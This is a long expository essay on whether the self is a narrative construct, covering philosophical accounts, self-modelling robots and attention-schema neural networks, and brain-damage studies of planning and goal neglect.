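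A single injury could also harm many kinds of planning by damaging the map. If a faulty instrument places the ship ten miles too far west, all three officers will plan from the wrong starting point. A patient with a damaged self-model might likewise plan badly for many different goals. A doctor could test whether the injury damaged the map or a search by giving the patient the Tower of Hanoi, because its solution doesn't depend on who or where the player is. If the patient solved it as well as before, the injury probably damaged the map.

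### Did Dennett think the story was idle?

Ismael's third system does not match Dennett's theory in *Consciousness Explained*, where the Joycean machine does much to steer behaviour. She acknowledges this in a note that quotes the relevant passages, and treats the termite comparison as the part of Dennett's work that does not fit the rest.

Even the paper that contains the termite comparison is more moderate than Ismael's third system, because its "Head of Mind" has some influence on behaviour. By 2014 she had accepted that neither Dennett nor Metzinger, in the details of their theories, denies that people form a deliberative point of view that can affect what they do.

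The third system may still describe particular episodes well. A split-brain patient's left hemisphere may produce an explanation for a movement that began in the right hemisphere, while something other than that explanation controls the hand. An hour later the same patient may plan a bus journey and follow the plan. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of ordinary life involves following plans in this way. Ismael, like Dennett, expects people to deliberate a good deal less than they think they do.

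### People who do not live in stories

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Strawson argued against the assumption, shared by many theories of the self, that people ordinarily experience their lives as stories. He also rejected the claim that they need to do so to live well or to be fully persons.

Strawson's argument depends on a difference between two kinds of people. Diachronic people naturally think of the self they are now as something that existed in the more distant past and will exist in the more distant future. Episodic people do not, although they know they have been the same human being throughout their lives. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up towards him, and he accepts that this happened to Galen Strawson, but he has no sense that it happened to the self he is now aware of being.

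Poor memory does not explain this either. Strawson points to John Updike, who had an excellent memory and still wrote of a persistent feeling that he was just beginning. The past can also shape people who do not think of it as part of a story, just as practice shapes a musician's playing even if the musician remembers none of the sessions.

Theories that make narrative necessary for being an agent or a person are most at risk. Strawson quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor's claim that seeing one's life as a story is an "inescapable structural requirement of human agency", and Marya Schechtman's claim that nobody develops fully as a person without an explicit narrative of their life. If Strawson has no such narrative, yet writes books, keeps appointments and takes responsibility for what he does, he is a counterexample to both claims.

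A defender could reply that even an Episodic person has to tell small stories, because making coffee requires thinking ahead and doing things in the right order. Strawson answers that this makes the theory trivial, because "narrative" then just means planning. On his account, people who live their lives as narratives also look for a pattern in their lives, or at least in large parts of them. Many tell the story in a familiar form, such as a quest, and many unknowingly revise the facts.

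Strawson relies largely on his own experience and on a list of writers who seem Episodic to him, but introspection could miss a story that influences him without his noticing. He accuses his opponents of assuming that everyone is like them. His own argument doesn't need such an assumption, because one agent without a life story is enough to refute a claim about all agents.

Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, readily recognises himself in the description of an Episodic person and agrees that many claims about narrative and the self are overstated. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson limits the narrative theory of identity without offering a valid alternative, and she allows for a very small number of exceptions to the theory. With those exceptions, the theory may still describe most people, but a requirement of agency must hold for every agent.

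Strawson's case is less of a problem for Ismael's theory. He knows many facts about his past and knows which human being they concern, so he has the kind of record that would let him keep a promise. He lacks the feeling that the earlier parts of the record are about his present self, but the theory doesn't require that feeling, just as a ship doesn't need feelings about where it was last week. His case may not be a problem for Velleman's mechanism either. Strawson says he has a good grasp of his own personality, and Maria only has to think of herself as someone who swims on Tuesdays. She doesn't need to know how swimming fits into her life as a whole.

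If Episodic people plan as well as everyone else, a strong narrative self is not necessary for good planning. Researchers could test this by comparing Episodic and Diachronic people on tasks of different lengths, such as arranging a dinner and saving for a house. If Episodic people did worse only on the longer tasks, the cause might be that they cared less about the distant future rather than that they were worse at finding a plan. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask everyone to plan for somebody else.

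### The average of a character

A life story can steer a person's behaviour and still be wrong about that person. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo considers Tim, who sincerely believes he is a loving brother but is hostile. It would be absurd to say that Tim punched his brother because the hero of Tim's life story is a loving brother. So if the self is just the hero of the story, it will often be useless for explaining what people do.

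Sebo agrees that stories have effects, and credits Velleman with working out how people make the facts fit their stories. A man who wrongly believes he is a great artist may practise for years and eventually become one. His belief caused him to practise, since the great artist he believed in did not yet exist. The representation of a self can therefore affect behaviour even when the character it describes cannot, just as a false rumour about a bank can start a run on it.

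The distinction also shows that Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity is ambiguous. Believing that your head weighs a hundred pounds doesn't raise your centre of gravity, but Dennett's self seems to depend partly on what people say about themselves. Sebo proposes that the self is the character people are trying to describe, whether or not they succeed. He calls it a centre of psychological gravity, a simple set of dispositions in the middle of all the changing ones a person actually has.

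In his example, someone spends about half their time with religious friends, when their confidence that God exists is 0.6, and the other half with atheists, when it is 0.4. The centre is 0.5. If they spent three quarters of their time with the religious friends, a weighted average would move it to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. This weighted average is closer to the physicist's rule than anything Dennett offers, and it makes the self a matter of fact that a person can be wrong about.

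The centre can also help with decisions. Sebo imagines someone who values work slightly more than family when at work, and family slightly more when at home. This person must choose between a promotion, their present job and a demotion that would leave more time for the family. The table adds illustrative scores.

| Option | Score at work | Score at home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 10 | 2 | 6 |
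| Present job | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Demotion | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The person would choose the promotion at the office and the demotion at the kitchen table. The present job has the highest average but is never their favourite at any moment. Someone who asks what they value "deep down" and acts on the answer will keep the present job. Their picture of themselves has then changed what they do, and has probably spared them from regretting the choice every evening or every morning.

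Averages can mislead as well. A manager who is patient with her staff and harsh with her children has a middling temper on average, but that average predicts her behaviour wrongly both at the office and at home. Sebo accepts that predictions from the centre are only approximate. He would assign a centre to each personality of someone with a dissociative disorder, and he thinks using several centres is sometimes useful for other people too. It is also unclear how to average traits that have no natural scale, such as loyalty and wit.

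A person would have a centre however many parts they were made of, just as an object does. The averages in the table would be the same whether the scores came from one search that responds to its surroundings or from two searches that take over in different places.

### Artifacts, dollars and the Equator

Dennett was still defending his view in 2016, in an exchange with the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. In *Making sense of ourselves*, Baker (2016) argued that the view seemed plausible only because he used "us" sometimes for human beings and sometimes for the fictional characters he called selves. When Dennett wrote that we are all virtuoso novelists, for example, "we" had to mean human beings, because characters do not write novels. But if we are our selves, on his theory we are the characters.

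Baker also criticised Schechtman's view that people create themselves as persons through their narratives. A story may shape someone's personality, but the person must already exist to have a story. So narrative alone cannot explain what makes someone the same person over time.

This seems right, but it barely weakens a theory about character. Velleman makes a similar distinction. A man in an identity crisis may say he no longer knows who he is, though no one, including him, doubts that he is the same man as before. Dennett can also avoid the ambiguity by saying that the human organism writes the story and the self is the character in it. He would then have to use "we" more carefully, but he could keep most of the theory.

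Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, replied that Baker had overlooked the kind of fiction that theorists use, such as the Equator and centres of gravity. He denied that such things are illusions and called them abstractions, like dollars, poems and software, which are not made of matter but depend on material things. In his account, the self is an artifact of people's everyday efforts to make sense of what they and others do.

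Hiller argues against views of this kind in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, saying that if there are no real selves, telling stories cannot create them. But at least some kinds of thing, such as dollars, do seem to come into existence in a similar way. There were no dollars until people began to treat certain objects and records as money, and now there are facts about how many dollars a person owes. A critic could still say that a self that exists the way a dollar does is not what people thought they had.

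Dennett's examples also differ in how they affect steering. The Equator affects a ship's course only through sailors' beliefs about it. Navigation software controls the rudder, so changing the program can change the course. Velleman and Ismael treat the constructed self as more like the software, and engineers have built machines that steer by models of themselves. Sebo's centre is more like the Equator, since it affects a decision only through someone's estimate of where it lies.

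According to Dennett, people make sense of what they do by assuming a single central source of meaning, intention and understanding. They can act on this assumption even if it is false. Someone who keeps a promise from last year because "I" made it, or turns down a job because it is not "me", behaves more like a being with one such source, however many processes produced the decision.

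## Self-models as working parts of control systems (1970 to the present)

Ismael's ship steers by a map that includes the ship itself. Engineers and computer scientists have long asked whether good control requires such a self-model, and some have built machines to test this. Several of these machines perform much better with a model of their own body or attention, which helps explain why a brain might build one.

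### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that control requires a model. In their theorem, a system has possible states S, a regulator has possible responses R, and a fixed rule assigns each combination of state and response one outcome from a set Z. Each state has a stable probability, and the regulator's behaviour is the probability that it gives each response in each state.

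Conant and Ashby define regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. To keep the proof short, they also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, which means it always gives the same response to the same state.

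Consider a greenhouse where cold, mild and hot days are equally likely. The table shows the temperature inside for each response.

| Weather | Heater on | Everything off | Fan on | Roof open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| Mild | 30 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| Hot | 40 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

If the controller leaves the heater and fan off, the greenhouse is at 10, 20 and 30 degrees equally often, and the entropy of its temperature is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it runs the heater on cold days, the fan on hot days and neither on mild days, the temperature is always 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

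If the controller tosses a coin on hot days to choose between running the fan and leaving everything off, the temperature will be 20 degrees on five days out of six and 30 degrees on the sixth, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Choosing the fan more often makes the more common outcome even more common, which always lowers entropy. So an optimal regulator never chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It can still toss a coin between the fan and the open roof, because both give 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". It does just as well if it drops one of the two responses, and it then has one response for each state.

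The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The greenhouse controller could consist of two wires, one from a cold sensor to the heater and one from a heat sensor to the fan. John Wentworth wrote in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen in mathematics, because people usually expect a model to reconstruct a system's variables. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the theorem correct but trivial. If a greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees by itself, the simplest optimal regulator gives the same response to every state, so even doing nothing can count as a model.

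Also, low entropy means only that the outcome is steady. A greenhouse that stayed at exactly 2 degrees would kill the tomatoes but still have a perfect score.

Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment, but many artificial life systems perform tasks with no obvious model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore argue instead that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This resembles Dennett's view of selves, since the model belongs to the best interpretation of the agent and need not be a part inside it.

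None of this establishes a model of the self. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The regulated system includes the bird and the gun but not the variables in the hunter's brain, which belong to the regulator. By this argument, an organism would need to model only those parts of itself that it had to regulate.

Wentworth's repair adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the regulator can carry forward and can force it to build an internal model. Suppose the greenhouse controller receives the weather forecast at dawn but does not receive the name of the crop it must protect until noon. It cannot store a single response in advance, because the right one depends on the crop. It could store a response for each possible crop, but with fifty crops this would take far more memory than storing the forecast.

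So a model is useful to a system that has limited memory and must be able to take on new goals. But the model in this example describes the weather, and the controller could use it with one general search or a separate rule for every crop.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

A robot that loses part of a leg can learn to walk again by trial and error, but this usually takes hundreds or thousands of physical attempts. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported a four-legged robot that needed far fewer, because it tested movements on a model of itself. The robot had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for tilt. Its program had no information about how the parts of its body fitted together.

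The robot began with a random movement and recorded the result. The program produced 15 candidate models of the body and adjusted them to fit the recording. The program then searched for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot performed it. The program discarded candidates that had predicted the wrong tilt, a process that Bongard compared to natural selection in an interview with Scientific American. After 16 cycles, the program took the most accurate model and searched for a sequence of movements that would carry the simulated body forward. The robot tried to walk only after this search.

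The researchers compared this method with two others that used random movements. One performed all 16 movements before building any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. All three used about the same amount of computation, and each ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements that separate the models |
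|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

With 30 runs each, the difference between 13 successes and 7 or 8 could be due to chance. The evidence for an advantage after damage is stronger, because the third method's errors were smaller and varied much less from run to run. Even so, an error of 2.2 centimetres is large for a leg that was now 9.7 centimetres long.

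The third method still got the body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and the robot could not compare a model with its actual body. But runs in which the surviving models agreed tended to produce more accurate models, so the researchers used the run with the most agreement. They developed 30 gaits on the model from that run and tried them on the physical robot. The robot consistently moved forward, which it did not do with random movements, but the distances did not exactly match the model's predictions. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to friction and to symmetrical postures, which make it hard to predict which way a body will go. According to Scientific American, the intact robot moved somewhat like an inchworm, and the damaged one hobbled.

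In Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury*, Lipson said that the robot "does not have a single model of itself, but many". It settled on one model to walk. Its program ran three searches: one for models that fitted the recordings, one for movements that would distinguish between the models, and one for gaits. Engineers could ask for a left turn instead of forward motion without changing the model, so the self-model could serve a search whose goal could be changed. But it represented only limbs and joints, so inspecting it would reveal how long the legs were but not how many searches had used it.

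An inaccurate self-model can also make a search work better for some goals than for others. If the model predicts friction badly, the program will probably be better at finding gaits that lift the feet than gaits that slide them. That would violate claim C, that a search works equally well whatever the goal, even though the robot has no competing goals.

Self-models may be more useful for robots with complicated bodies and, by extension, for animals with many joints. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that planned with a self-model against a baseline that learned its behaviour directly. The number of independent ways a robot could move accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the self-model helped (R² = 0.90).

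### A model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has applied the same reasoning to attention, the process by which the brain selects a few signals for deeper processing. He first proposed his attention schema theory in 2011. The brain uses a model of the body to control movement, and he thinks it likewise uses a simplified model of attention, the attention schema, to control attention. The schema represents what attention is currently on and helps predict where it will go next and what effects it will have.

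Graziano also uses the schema to explain why people say they are conscious. According to *The attention schema theory*, when someone looks at an apple, the brain represents its colour and shape. This representation competes with others for the brain's limited resources, and if it wins, the brain is attending to the apple. The brain then also represents this attention, as if being attended to were a property of the apple, like being red or round. When the person says "I am aware of the apple", they are reporting the content of that model.

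Because the attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals, the person describes something non-physical that seems to take hold of the apple. Graziano calls this a caricature rather than an illusion, because a caricature exaggerates or simplifies something real. As in Metzinger's account of transparency, people take the model's content for reality.

The theory predicts that people will have poor control over their attention to things they are not aware of. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) cites experiments in which a stimulus attracted people's attention although they were unaware of it. They could not keep their attention on the stimulus when it was useful, suppress that attention when the stimulus was a distraction, or shift their attention to one side. These results fit the theory, but a signal outside awareness might also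 fail to guide deliberate control for reasons unrelated to a schema.

A common objection to Graziano's account of consciousness is that a simplified model of attention would explain why people describe awareness incompletely, but not why experience seems impossible to reduce to anything physical. People's picture of their own digestion is also very incomplete, yet they don't tend to think digestion is non-physical. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) reports that David Chalmers and François Kammerer make closely related criticisms. Graziano could be wrong about consciousness and still be right that the brain controls attention with a model of it.

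### Catching a ball in the noise

Wilterson and Graziano tested the claim about control with a neural network that played a simple video game. A ball fell through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels over ten time steps, and the network had to catch it with a paddle. The network had a movable "spotlight" of attention, a window of 3 by 3 pixels that was free of noise. Everywhere else, random noise hid the ball almost completely. The ball could change direction on the way down, so the network had to keep moving the spotlight to follow it.

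The network also received a second grid, its attention schema, which showed the position of the spotlight but not the ball. The network gained half a point for each step on which the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point for each step on which it didn't, so the maximum was 5 points. After 150,000 training games, it scored about 3.5, which means it kept the ball in the spotlight on about 85% of steps. It caught the ball in about 70% of games.

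When the researchers blanked the second grid during test games, the network did much worse. Networks they trained without the schema from the beginning reached only about 0.4 points, or 54% of steps. These networks still received some information about the spotlight, since it was the one patch of the noisy picture that was always clear. Wilterson and Graziano concede that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to do without the second grid.

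But they had supplied the network with a perfect display of its own attention, so the experiment could not show that a system would build such a model by itself or that a rough one would be good enough. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, addressed both questions. They replaced the display with a black square that the network moved separately from the spotlight. Both started in the same place and dropped one row at each step, and the network chose whether each went straight down or diagonally to the left or right. In their version, the network could score at most 4 points for tracking and 2 for catching.

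| The extra square | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| The network moves it as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| It moves at random during the test | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| It is absent during the test | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| It is absent during training too | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| It always matches the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The network had learned to use the square to keep track of its own attention. The square did not copy the spotlight's movements exactly, but the network performed as well as one with an exact copy. Another network could identify the spotlight's position 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone, and 81% of the time from the picture and the square together. An inaccurate self-model can be as useful as an accurate one if it supplies information missing elsewhere.

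The square mattered most at intermediate noise levels. When noise blackened everything outside the spotlight, the spotlight's position was obvious, and moving the square at random did little harm. Piefke and colleagues trained only one network at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain. But it makes sense that a system benefits from modelling a part of itself when that part is important and hard to observe.

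Wilterson and Graziano's network also shows that a simple self-model can be useful to a system that is not a general reasoner. The network estimated how many points each available move would lead to and usually chose the best, but it did not compare whole plans. Its goal was built into its training, so the researchers would have had to retrain it to make it dodge the ball. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, by contrast, could search for ways to reach different goals but had no self-model. However, the network's self-model represented only the position of a small window. A model of the whole organism, such as Metzinger describes, might be harder to use without a more general planner.

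### Networks that predict themselves

A self-model can also change the thing it represents. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small pictures or film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict the activity of their own internal units. Training minimised a combined error,

L = w_c L_c + w_s (â − a)² / n,

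where L_c is the classification error, a is the actual activity of n units, â is the network's prediction of that activity, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. A network can reduce the second term by making better predictions or by making its own activity easier to predict.

The networks seem to have done some of the latter. Compared with control networks that had the same structure but did not predict themselves, the self-predicting networks generally had connection strengths closer to zero and behaved as if they had fewer adjustable parts. Giving more importance to self-prediction usually strengthened the second effect. Accuracy changed little in most cases and rose slightly for film reviews, but it collapsed in the smallest digit networks when self-prediction was given too much importance.

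In Velleman's theory, someone who thinks of herself as a swimmer makes this true partly by swimming. These networks' self-predictions likewise became more accurate partly because the networks became more predictable. The comparison would be stronger with another control group of networks that had to predict something other than themselves, because almost any additional task might simplify a network somewhat.

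If self-prediction makes a system simpler, it may also make the system easier for others to predict. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that classified photographs of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention. A second network then received attention patterns from one of these networks and had to distinguish real patterns from scrambled ones, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

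| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without one | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Receivers did somewhat better if they had a schema, but whether the sender had one mattered far more. In another experiment, pairs of networks took turns colouring a picture and scored higher if they avoided choosing the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04 points, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour larger areas while its partner stayed cautious, which suggests that the partner had become easier to predict. Minsky thought that people's images of themselves help make them predictable to their friends, and the experiments show a simple version of this in machines.

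The schema did not help the networks classify photographs, or learn a second classification task after the first. So the benefit seems to be specific to tasks that involve attention, as one would expect if a self-model mainly helps a system control or communicate what it represents. This evidence is weak, because the comparisons had too little statistical power to reliably detect a small improvement. Classifying photographs also requires no planning, so these tests could not detect an effect on general search.

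Engineers are still developing the idea. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds a model of attention into transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. As Farrell and colleagues acknowledge, attention in a transformer is very different from human attention. Such results therefore show what a model of attention can do for a controller, but not whether human brains contain one.

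Wilterson and Graziano suggest that people have an attention schema, a model of their own attention, and that complex plans depend on it. To peel an apple, a person must attend to the drawer, the knife, the refrigerator and the apple in turn, and probably could not carry out the plan without being aware of them. If this is right, damage to the attention schema would disrupt plans for almost any goal, whether one search process or several had produced them. A neurologist might then mistake the damage for the loss of a single general planner. To check, the neurologist could guide the patient's attention from outside by lighting up each object when it is needed. If the patient could then complete many different tasks, the ability to plan them had probably survived.

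## Self-related thought and problem solving in the brain (1991 to the present)

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, have described patients who fail to carry out plans but seem still able to make them, and others who cannot recall or imagine events in their own lives but still reason well. Both kinds of patient provide evidence about whether the brain systems that support a person's account of themselves also solve new problems. If one process did both, damage to it should impair both. A dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps another, suggests that the two abilities depend at least partly on different processes.

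### Losing hold of a goal

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, described three people whose head injuries had damaged the front part of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests of frontal function. But all three had severe trouble with two tests that required them to do several simple jobs over 15 to 30 minutes. In one, they had 15 minutes to divide among six tasks. In the other, they ran errands in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out how to send a postcard, while following rules such as spending as little money as possible.

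The patients typically spent too long on one job. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not revive it later unless something in front of them prompted it. A woman comparing loaves in a bakery sees nothing that reminds her of the postcard, so she keeps comparing. On Ismael's ship, this would be like choosing a good route and marking the turn on the map, but not looking at the map again until the ship had passed the turn.

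The patients' intelligence scores may overstate how well they could reason. Shallice and Burgess used the Wechsler scales, which average many subtests, and some of these, such as vocabulary, depend mainly on what a person already knows. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, tested three patients with major frontal damage and Wechsler IQs between 126 and 130. These patients scored about 30 points lower on average on the Culture Fair, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, likewise argue that such patients' intelligence can seem intact or impaired depending on how it is measured.

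Puzzles like these measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when knowledge and experience are little help. People who do well on them also tend to do well on many other tests. Psychologists call the factor they think explains these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. Anyone looking for a single problem solver in the brain might start with *g*.

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, proposed that *g* largely reflects how the frontal lobes control behaviour. They studied goal neglect, in which someone understands and remembers a requirement but disregards it. Baddeley had met an extreme case, a patient who was given scissors and some string and told not to cut the string yet. He started cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake he carried on, saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

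Baddeley and Duncan produced a milder version in healthy people with a fast reading task. Each trial starts with the words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT. Then 13 pairs of letters or numbers flash up side by side in about five seconds, and the participant reads aloud any letters on that side. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears in the middle. A plus means watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus means watch the left.

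Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, though all of them could state the rule when the experimenter asked afterwards. Five of seven patients with mainly frontal head injuries also failed these trials (71%, compared with 17% of the healthy group). If both groups had the same underlying failure rate, a gap this large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. Baddeley and Duncan do not report separately whether the seven patients could repeat the rule, so the evidence that people neglect a rule they can state is clearer for the healthy participants.

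Those participants could also follow the rule. Seven of the 15 began to do so in the next set of trials, after the experimenter asked them to repeat the rule and questioned some of them after every trial. All 41 people in a group aged 60 to 70 eventually succeeded once the experimenter pointed out their mistakes.

A new goal should be enough to redirect a retargetable search. These participants had one and understood it, but it did not change their behaviour until somebody stressed it. Acting on a goal therefore seems to require a separate step beyond being able to state it, and that step can fail even when the person is able to pursue the goal. A participant who could recite all the rules might sincerely have said he was following them while he ignored one.

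Goal neglect was associated with low fluid intelligence. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair ignored the sign, and nobody who scored more than one above average did, though few people were at either extreme. Among the older participants, neglect correlated at 0.54 with errors on the Culture Fair but only 0.05 with vocabulary scores. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) Baddeley and Duncan suggest that in both tasks people must identify several requirements and satisfy them together. For example, the answer to a visual puzzle might have to match a pattern in shape, length and shading, although the instructions mention none of these.

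Low fluid intelligence does not explain trouble with errands, even though this trouble looks like goal neglect spread over a quarter of an hour. *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2013) summarises the group's earlier research on frontal patients. Lower fluid intelligence entirely explained their poor results in sorting cards by changing rules and in listing words that begin with a given letter, but did not explain their poor results in multitasking and in understanding other people.

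Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, found the same with 30 healthy people and 32 patients who had localised damage in various parts of the brain. One test simulated a job interview at a hotel. Participants had nine minutes for three tasks, such as sorting bills by customer, and had to spend about equal time on each. They could check the time by turning round a clock that faced away from them.

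The score was the difference in seconds between the time a participant spent on each job and three minutes, added up across the jobs, so someone who spent all nine minutes on one job would score 720. The patients averaged 335 and the healthy group 158. Someone would score about 335 by spending nearly six minutes on one job and just over a minute and a half on each of the others. The patients also did worse at judging everyday situations in short stories, and took longer to change tasks after a long run of the same one. All these differences remained after Smith and colleagues allowed for fluid intelligence.

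If the patients had lost a single ability to organise their behaviour, those who did badly on one of these tests should have done badly on the others. Smith and colleagues compared five measures and found a significant correlation in only one of the ten pairs. They think such tests are sensitive to brain damage because each combines many processes, any of which can fail. But with 32 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so they could have missed moderate correlations.

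Smith and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tom Manly and his colleagues, in which patients did better on the hotel test when an occasional sound interrupted them and turned their attention back to the overall goal. The sound contained no advice about what to do next. So at least some patients could still choose sensibly when something made them reconsider, but had trouble remembering to reconsider on their own.

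### Reasoning without a past

A motorcycle accident in 1981 left a man known as K.C. with widespread brain damage and almost no hippocampus, a structure on both sides of the brain that people need to remember events. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he lost episodic memory, the ability to relive events, from any point in his life, and could no longer imagine events happening to him. But he kept much of his semantic memory, or knowledge of facts, including facts he had learned about himself before the accident. His general intellect, language and working memory survived, as did executive functions such as planning and switching between tasks. His verbal fluency was in the low average range, perhaps because he had become slower in general.

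The accident left K.C. quiet and reserved, but he could still describe his earlier personality, and he agreed with others that he had once been an outgoing thrill-seeker. Someone in his position might know that he used to ride motorcycles without being able to relive any of the rides.

*Sameness and the self* describes a clearer test of this kind of self-knowledge. D.B., a 79-year-old man, had gone without oxygen during a cardiac arrest and afterwards could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced. Researchers twice gave him a list of personality traits and asked how well each described him. His daughter, who lived with him, rated him on the same traits. His answers were consistent, agreed with how other people saw him, and were as good as those of healthy people his age. K.C. showed a similar pattern.

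Another patient, W.J., temporarily lost her memory of her first semester at university after a head injury. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* includes her among several patients whose loss of episodic memory had no real effect on how they rated themselves.

A person can therefore lose their memories of past events and still have a fair idea of what they are like. Dennett's narrative self could survive this loss in a reduced form, with a personality, a job and a home town but no remembered episodes. K.C. does not seem to have needed such memories to reason.

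In terms of Ismael's model, he resembles a patient with a damaged map and a sound planner. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that neither K.C. nor D.B. could project himself into the future. It also mentions H.M., the most famous amnesic patient. Asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, H.M. replied "whatever is beneficial". The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin remarked that he seemed to have "no database to consult" about the days and years ahead.

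Her remark could explain the dissociation without two searches. A single planner that had lost its store of personal events could still solve a puzzle on the table, because the puzzle contains all the information it needs, but it would have little to work with in planning next summer. Two planners, one for puzzles and one for personal life, would produce the same pattern if the injury destroyed only the second. To choose between these, a psychologist could write down the relevant facts for K.C., such as who is coming to dinner, what they eat and when the shops close, and ask him to plan the evening. If he succeeded, the search had probably survived.

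The contrast between K.C. and the frontal patients is also less clear than it might seem, because he would probably have failed the shopping test too. Shallice and Burgess's patients could remember their errands but failed to organise them. K.C. kept his executive function but lost his memory for events and could not form lasting memories of new ones, so he could have failed for a different reason.

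*Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes a more complete but brief loss of the narrative self. A 27-year-old businessman woke up one morning not knowing who or where he was. Clinical scans found nothing wrong. After about two days he recovered most of his memories, but not those of the previous four and a half years. About a month after the amnesia began, researchers found that his attention, language and executive function were normal.

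By then he knew his name again, so the tests do not show how well he reasoned without it. But on the first morning, when he did not know who he was, he solved a small problem by finding his ID card in his wallet and learning his name and profession from it. He still had a body, a point of view and presumably the minimal self.

### A network for many kinds of hard task

Brain scans of healthy people offer another way to look for a general problem solver. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen levels, which change with the activity of neurons. Researchers have found a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active during many kinds of demanding task. John Duncan calls it the multiple-demand network. According to *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, it includes parts of the outer surface of the frontal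 lobe, the insula, the anterior cingulate on the brain's inner surface, and a groove in the parietal lobe. Other researchers call roughly the same regions the cognitive control network.

In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher tested how wide a range of tasks engages these regions. As *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes, all the participants read sentences and lists of non-words. Some also did arithmetic, remembered words or locations, or took the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. Each task had an easy and a hard version, and the same frontal and parietal regions responded more to the hard versions across these varied tasks.

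Fedorenko and her colleagues analysed each person's brain separately. This matters because language regions lie beside multiple-demand regions in the frontal lobe, and their exact positions differ from person to person. If one woman's arithmetic region sits where another's language region does, averaging their scans can make two specialised regions look like one general one. An overlap found within individual brains is therefore stronger evidence for a general region. Assem, Glasser and colleagues later compared three types of task in 449 people in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020), and identified a core of ten areas in each hemisphere.

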